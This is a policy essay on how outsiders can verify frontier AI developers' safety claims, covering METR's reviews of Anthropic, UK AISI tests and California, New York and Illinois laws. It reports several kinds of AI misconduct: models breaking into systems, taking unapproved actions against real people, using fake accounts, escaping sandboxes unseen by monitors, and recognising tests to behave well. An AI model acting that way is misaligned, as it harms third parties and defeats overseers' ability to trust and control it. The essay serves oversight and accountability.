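Anthropic supplied real examples of two of these failures in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported from the company's own disclosure that its filters for bioweapons-related material were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic then revised an earlier risk rating for the worse. Nobody could have found the gap by reading the company's earlier report, because the people who wrote it didn't know, but someone comparing the system's logs with the company's stated precautions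 might have found it.

In the other example, preparing records for an outside evaluator made a developer's evidence more accurate before the evaluator had read any of them. Anthropic searched 141,000 test logs and found three break-ins by its models, but the search missed a set of logs. Staff came across the missing set in August while assembling records to share with the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident in it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

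### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, has done some of the most detailed public checking of whether a company's evidence shows that risk is low. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous rating.

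Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that conclusion with eight claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain situations. It also says the argument could fail if models hide more, or recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

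Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of this report, which contains material missing from the public one. They call their review "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, Anthropic had supplied other material along with its drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In 2026 the reviewers could test Anthropic's reasoning but mostly had to trust its records and test results. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes and did not change its conclusions.

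Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. That reason for agreeing gets weaker as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much harsher about the evidence itself. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. The two judgments are compatible, because a risk can be low even when the evidence that it is low is weak.

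Some invented numbers show how poor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned, and that a well-behaved model always passes the company's assessment. If the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned falls to about half a percent:

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

If it catches only 20% of them, passing barely changes anything:

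(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

In both cases the company can accurately report that the model passed. To find out which case applies, a checker has to test the assessment itself, for example by running it on models that researchers have trained to misbehave.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not overturn their overall view, because they had based it on the models' limited abilities. But a member of the public whose confidence rested on the monitoring would have been relying on something the better-informed reviewers trusted less.

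### More access, less to show for it

Anthropic has since given outsiders a much closer look. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had begun to receive nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). For a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

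The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence the evaluators could and could not discuss. This is a sensible compromise, because readers can see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't judge for themselves.

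Access also changed what METR could say about a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning line. In its public report, Anthropic called the speedup from AI significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in the private version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may well have been accurate as a best guess, but it didn't disclose how close that guess was to the warning line.

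When an evaluator gets deeper access, the public has to trust the company less and the evaluator more. Not everyone will accept that exchange. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has at the company.

### Why a good score may mean little

Even an honest company with a capable evaluator has to rely on tests, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. The most awkward problem is that models may realize they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of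 whether it behaves as intended.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that suspicion, so the figure doesn't make 96% of the results worthless. But it does mean that good behavior could reflect either how the model normally acts or its suspicion that it is being tested. AISI and Anthropic have already run into this problem. In an earlier AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 took unapproved actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety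 tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test.

Tests of ability have a different weakness, because they show only what the testers managed to get out of the model. A model can look weaker than it is if testers make too few attempts, if it lacks the tools it needs, or if it deliberately underperforms. Tests can also become too easy to be informative. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability.

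Even an accurate result can support quite different headlines. In one AISI experiment, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which adds that the calculation leaves out runs in which the model refused, and that it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused at the same rate in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unseen in about 16% of all runs there:

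0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

A company could truthfully publish either number. The lower one is more relevant if the model reliably refuses, and the higher one if an attacker has found a way around its refusals. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, so neither figure describes what an ordinary customer would encounter.

Test results also go out of date. If a developer retrains a model, gives it new tools or connects it to new software, tests of the earlier version are weak evidence about the current one. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI had given models internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. After the incident with Mythos 5, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and it could resume most testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)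 describes. Those controls were clearly necessary, but they may also make the tests look less realistic to the model.

### Repeated tests, records and monitoring

Running a test many times helps catch rare behavior. AISI saw the problem in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss it 79% of the time, and ten runs would miss it about 10% of the time. If a model misbehaved only once in 1,000 runs, a test of 43 runs would miss it 96% of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But more runs won't expose a model that recognizes the test and behaves well every time.

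Records of ordinary work are better for that, because the model isn't being tested when it produces them. A checker can look for unauthorized actions in months of real use and compare the model's behavior there with its behavior in tests. In March, METR (2026) relied partly on real use when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. However, this kind of evidence arrives too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model, and a few weeks without a major incident is weak evidence about behavior that would appear only when the stakes were higher.

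Developers can also have far more transcripts than people can read. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A verifier who relies on such a search needs to know how often the AI reviewer misses relevant transcripts, and could find out by planting known examples among them.

Monitoring data applies the same idea to what a system is doing now. Commonly, one AI system monitors another's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can raise an alarm before harm occurs. But written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网科技, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. This ability also lets a model do more planning that a monitor can't see.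 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Monitoring is still worth having. In AISI's sandbox experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But somebody has to check a company's claim that it monitors its models. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research checked OpenAI's monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), they could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, interviewed about a dozen staff, and found several new ways to defeat the system. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards,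 but METR has not checked this.

### How sure an auditor can be

An auditor who combines all these methods still has to tell readers how far to trust the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to measure how strongly an audit supports its findings, whichever of the four claims it examines. The contributors include Stosz and Chen from the Carnegie report's writing group and Ball from its advisory group. Chen and two other contributors were then at METR. The paper is therefore partly a case for auditing made by people who do it or want more of it.

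Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors would use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole, including models it uses only in-house. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

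On that scale, METR's October review seems closer to level 1 because it depended on a single company document. The eleven weeks spent inside Anthropic seem closer to level 2. Neither could rule out deception, nor could any auditor California might certify today.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access, in proportion to the assurance they offer, to the inside of the model, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, its governance records and its staff. Because companies will worry about secrets, the paper proposes that only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality terms. The full report would go to the board, executives and in some cases a regulator, while the public would get a summary. The regulator's copy seems particularly important after the November redactions, because otherwise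 nobody outside the company and its auditor can see the evidence behind the verdict.

Some claims can be verified with existing methods. Checking whether a company tested a model before 50 people used it takes dated logs and a few interviews, much like an ordinary financial audit. Rerunning a test takes more skill and access to the model. Judging whether a whole argument for low risk succeeds is much harder, and even the best evaluators may be unable to tell. It would therefore make sense for California to require checks of company records first, without waiting for researchers to solve the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested.

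Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse once any of them stopped being true. Areas that change slowly, such as governance, would get periodic deep reviews. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor for changes in between. For the invented hacking test, the finding might hold only until the company retrained the model or gave it new tools. METR's agreement that misalignment risk was low would need a condition about capability, since capability was METR's main reason for agreeing. That agreement covered Anthropic's models as of July, and by 2 December AISI was publishing results for a newer one.

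## Who does the checking and who enforces the law

Verification only works if someone can obtain the evidence and someone can act on it. California has divided these jobs among groups with very different powers.

| Who | What they can see | What they can demand | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, reports from the public | The filings that SB 53 requires, but no further records | Review incidents, pass incident reports to other officials, publish a yearly report |
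| Attorney General | Published documents, employees' disclosures, evidence from investigations | Company records, by subpoena | Sue |
| Safety employees | Much of the company's internal work | Monthly updates on concerns they raise through a large developer's anonymous channel | Go to the Attorney General or federal authorities; sue over retaliation |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Nothing under SB 53 | Report their findings, within the terms of their agreement |

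Cal OES gets the earliest official warnings but can't fine anyone. It may pass incident reports to the Attorney General, but it is unclear whether it could also tell the Attorney General that a company's confidential summary contradicted its public framework. The Attorney General could demand the summary from the company, but would first need a reason to ask.

### Fines and lawsuits

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement that the law forbids, failing to report a critical safety incident, or not following its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and can be up to $1 million per violation.

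The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. If a promised safety test would delay a release by a week and cost the company $10 million in profit, skipping the test and paying the maximum fine would leave it $9 million better off, even if it was certain to be caught.

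SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company that breaks a promise for 90 days has committed one violation or 90, so the maximum fine could be $1 million or $90 million. Even so, a large company would probably worry more about bad publicity and private lawsuits than about the fine.

An early allegation shows how hard the framework rule may be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that were missing. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI was therefore relying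 on ambiguity in its own framework. A court could discourage this by interpreting unclear promises against the company that made them, as courts often do with contracts, but only if the Attorney General brings a case.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. He had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

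Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Both allegations resemble violations that SB 53 penalizes. But an SB 53 claim would require a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's framework, or a breach of that framework. The older laws cover a much wider range of misconduct and let a judge order a company to change its practices. The unfair competition law also applies to business practices that other laws forbid, so a violation of SB 53 could support an unfair competition claim.

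The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But if a court counted a misleading promise once for each of a million users, the total would be $2.5 billion. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

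According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state apparently learned this only by asking. SB 53's loss-of-control clause covers only cases that cause death or injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report any of these to Cal OES.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified. That objection is partly fair, since Anthropic found break-ins by its own models. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, weeks before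 the attack, that its agents had escaped, and a similar accident at another lab doesn't rebut that allegation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta also has an unusual connection with OpenAI, whose conversion to a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with his office, as KQED notes. A rival that had always been an ordinary business wouldn't have needed such an agreement.

### Employees who speak up

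Employees may know about a broken promise months before any investigator does. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

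These employees have fairly strong protection. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

Winshell nevertheless called the protections an "illusion" because late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Moses considers the protections relatively good and a low priority for new legislation. The two views can be reconciled, since the law protects a small group well but leaves out many people who might notice a problem.

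A vague framework makes it riskier for employees to report problems. For example, a data engineer might discover that the software monitoring a new model has been off for three weeks. Safety isn't part of her job, so SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover her. If the company's framework committed it to continuous monitoring, she would be reporting a violation of the law, and California's general whistleblower statute would probably protect her. If the framework committed it only to "appropriate oversight", there might be no violation to report, and she could lose her job for describing a lawful but dangerous practice.

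The lack of protection for contractors is a bigger gap. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although they do much of the testing and training of models. Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, some of whom might have noticed before the company did. The state's November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. This seems one of the easiest improvements to make, because it would barely restrict a company that doesn't want to punish people for reporting problems.

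### Two laws about auditors

Newsom signed two auditing laws on 9 September 2026. Neither makes a developer undergo an audit, unlike a law in Illinois.

The enacted text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI models and systems. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and can control its conflicts of interest. It must also create procedures for suspending or removing an organization for reasons such as misrepresentation, poor cybersecurity or loss of independence. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework".

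A developer's main incentive to volunteer for an audit is legal. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the model was audited to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That seems a sensible balance, because a careful company gets some credit with a jury but not immunity, and an injured person's lawyer could presumably ask what the auditor found.

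Each certified organization must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods, funding and governance, but SB 813 doesn't require it to report what it found about any developer. If an organization found that a company had broken its framework, it could tell only the company and still meet all its reporting duties under the act, and the state might never find out.

AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. It creates a public register and a way to report misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 1 January 2029, anyone must register before selling or carrying out a covered audit in California. The Governor of California describes the law as covering auditors who check compliance with state law, so a group that studies a model's dangers without judging compliance may not need to register. Auditors must give the company a signed and dated report, and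 they can't retaliate against their own whistleblowers. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The law also forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final version, an auditor could apparently give a company a lenient review and ask it for a job a few days later. The ban on auditing with a conflicting interest might cover a deal made in advance, but such a deal would be hard to prove.

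### When the developer pays

SB 813 allows a verification organization to charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The organization may still want the company to hire it again.

An auditor with four clients that each pay $3 million a year could write a harsh report about one of them, collect the full fee, and lose the contract the following year. It would lose a quarter of its income without anyone breaking the rules, and it might not find a replacement because only a few companies train frontier models.

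The need for access to labs can influence auditors in the same way as money, even if they work for free. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs so that the labs will keep working with them (CalMatters, in the Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

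The state's November recommendations include licensing auditors and considering whether officials, instead of the companies, should assign them. An experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence that assigning auditors can work. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

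Rechecking will be harder for AI than for smoke, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is concealing its abilities. The experiment therefore supports independent checks of records and test scores more strongly than independent verdicts on overall risk. California could start with those checks, choosing auditors from a list of licensed ones and paying them from a fund to which all large frontier developers contribute.

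People who design auditing laws may also have their own interests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored an early draft of SB 813, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies the draft would have created. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which are often on opposite sides of lawsuits, both opposed that draft. Fathom's interest is a good reason to have officials set the criteria rather than prospective auditors, though it doesn't make Fathom's idea a bad one.

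### The September order and the November recommendations

Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, brought forward deadlines under both laws. The State of California must now publish the certification criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. It must have the auditor register ready by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The order doesn't change when AB 1405 starts requiring auditors to register.

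The order also gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work. The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named the experts as Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, and Rob Reich of Stanford. The state released the recommendations on 18 November.

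| What the order asked about | What the state recommended | What the law provides now |
|---|---|---|
| Placing verification organizations inside the labs of all large frontier developers | Mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment | Audits are voluntary |
| Independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments | Baseline standards set by the state, with independent verification | Developers write their own frameworks, and nobody has to verify them |
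| A "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works | Proof that developers can shut their models down, and power for the state to order it in an emergency | No such duty or power in SB 53 |
| A definition of critical safety incidents that includes a range of loss-of-control cases | Wider incident reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours | A narrow definition and a deadline of 15 days |

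All four changes need new legislation. A governor can hurry a state agency, but can't change SB 53's definition of an incident, add a shutdown power to the law or make developers accept auditors. Some smaller steps don't need a law. Cal OES could ask for more information on its reporting form, and the state could probably require independent verification of the AI products it buys.

Onsite verification would let auditors look at records and talk to staff without waiting for the company to prepare a presentation. But auditors who share an office with a company's staff for years can become reluctant to criticize them. Federal bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks and rotate them partly for this reason. California should also rotate its auditors if it puts them in labs. The Governor of California summarizes the recommendation as verification "through all stages" of a model's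 life, which would be possible whether or not auditors were permanently based at the lab.

The shutdown power has drawn the most attention, but it may be the least useful of the four in practice. According to the Lost Coast Outpost, officials could use it when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. OpenAI didn't refuse to stop the attack on Hugging Face. By the Attorney General's account, the company says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Officials with this power would not have known whose model to shut down. The power would matter more if a company kept running a model after a serious incident because stopping was expensive. Even then, the state couldn't recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

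A mistaken shutdown could also do harm, for instance if a hospital relied on the model. A law should state what evidence officials need, how quickly a court would review the order, and whether officials could stop one dangerous use while leaving the rest of the service running. Requiring developers to practice a shutdown is more clearly worthwhile, because a company could discover during a drill that it can't turn off every copy of the model.

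Several recommendations go beyond the order's four questions. The state would get the power to cap recursive self-improvement, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The disclosure rule should come first, because officials can't set a sensible limit on something they haven't measured. Another recommendation would fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This is an odd choice, because it would make auditing more expensive when the state wants more of it.

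### The developers' response

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the recommendations on issues such as independent evaluation. His support suggests that the ideas are workable for at least one leading lab. But it isn't independent confirmation of the Carnegie report's approach, because he co-wrote the report and helped lead the 2025 working group.

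OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements and says public institutions should evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. This is close to California's proposal on verification, but a company can support requirements in general and still oppose letting a state official switch off its product. The day before the state released its recommendations, Moses wrote that AI labs tend to oppose giving government that power, though he expected some version of it to pass.

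In a comment on Moses's post, a reader called Raemon argued that the next few models probably won't be unsafe and that safety requirements would be only a "speedbump" when training itself needs to slow down. If Raemon is right, the cap on recursive self-improvement matters more than the audits. But the cap also needs verification, because a company could otherwise exceed it without outsiders knowing.

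### Compared with the Carnegie report

The Carnegie report came out eight days before the state advisers' recommendations, so neither is a reply to the other, but both describe the same problems. Singer and colleagues call for action on evaluation capacity, incident information and recursive self-improvement, and the advisers made proposals on all three.

The two positions differ mainly over who sets the rules. The November recommendations would have the state, not the developers, set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", which would mean trusting developers less. Singer and colleagues never presented disclosure as the final stage, so the two positions are compatible in principle. But a mandatory standard depends on evaluators who can tell whether a company meets it, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show that even skilled evaluators are far from able to judge overall risk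 with confidence.

Mandatory verification of the existing disclosures would be the best compromise between the two approaches. Developers would remain free to design their own precautions, and the state would find out whether it can find enough competent auditors before relying on them to enforce stricter standards.

### What changes in January

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before the deadlines in his order. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could amend or withdraw the order, but the slower deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405 would still apply. Becerra seems unlikely to do so, since he has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to the Lost Coast Outpost, and supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign. He will also choose the heads of Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency, which may affect the quality of verification more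 than any single clause. The Attorney General is elected separately, so the suit against OpenAI doesn't depend on the new governor.

Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A bill with an urgency clause could take effect immediately, rather than in January 2028, if two thirds of each house vote for it. An urgent bill could widen the definition of an incident and shorten the reporting deadline, because Cal OES already has a portal to receive the reports. Mandatory audits would be harder to introduce quickly, since the state has until May to publish its criteria for certifying auditors.

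## How other states have copied and changed the law

Illinois has passed a law requiring the outside audits that California dropped from SB 53, and New York has given a state office power to write further disclosure rules. Both laws otherwise stay close to the text of SB 53, which Singer and colleagues write inspired them. All three define frontier models, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in almost identical words.

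New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of its wording from SB 53 but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

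Older descriptions of New York's act can mislead because the state has since amended it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* refers to a duty to assess "critical harm", a term that the amended definitions don't include. The first version of the bill also required outside evaluations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

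Illinois passed its law more easily. The state Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, 52 to 5 in May 2026, and the House approved it 110 to 0 without amendments, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

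### The three laws side by side

The New York column follows the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at the state's universities | Same thresholds as California |
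| Framework | Describe the company's approach to ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Incident definition | Four kinds of event | Same four | Same four |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
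| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Audits | Voluntary | None required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Responsible office | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
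| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except for frameworks and audits |

Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. California only requires a company to describe its approach, while New York requires a detailed description. New York's attorney general could argue that a promise to test models "at appropriate points in development" isn't detailed enough, which would be harder to argue in California.

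New York and Illinois also make large developers register. A developer must file a statement naming its contacts and main owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. SB 53 has no such register or fee.

New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, including for information that emerges after an incident. It could fill part of the gap that LaRoche found in all three laws by asking developers what evidence they kept and what their own investigations found. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as CSIS notes, so a safety researcher in New York would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

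Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a single model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, falls between the two, finding that New York moved closer to California but kept some marked differences. The common-model view is right about the documents, since a company can write one framework for all three states, but the patchwork view more accurately describes dealing with the regulators.

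### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. SB 315 sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first report may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

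The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks, redactions and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor could examine that procedure, but would have no clear duty to check whether the company had reported a particular incident on time.

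Section 10 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the audit is well suited to checking whether the company kept its promises. An auditor could tell from the access logs, for example, whether staff had used a new model before the company ran the test it had promised. The act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to rerun the test or judge whether the model is safe. The ban on misleading statements could raise those questions, since a wrong test score might mislead the public, but a cautious auditor will probably stick to the records.

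The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including the full text of redacted documents. The company may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

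The act is unclear on whether officials can see the redacted parts of the report. It gives them access on request to the report "with redactions", but it also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected them to obtain some. Legislators should give officials a clear right to the full report, because otherwise a company could redact the evidence of its violation.

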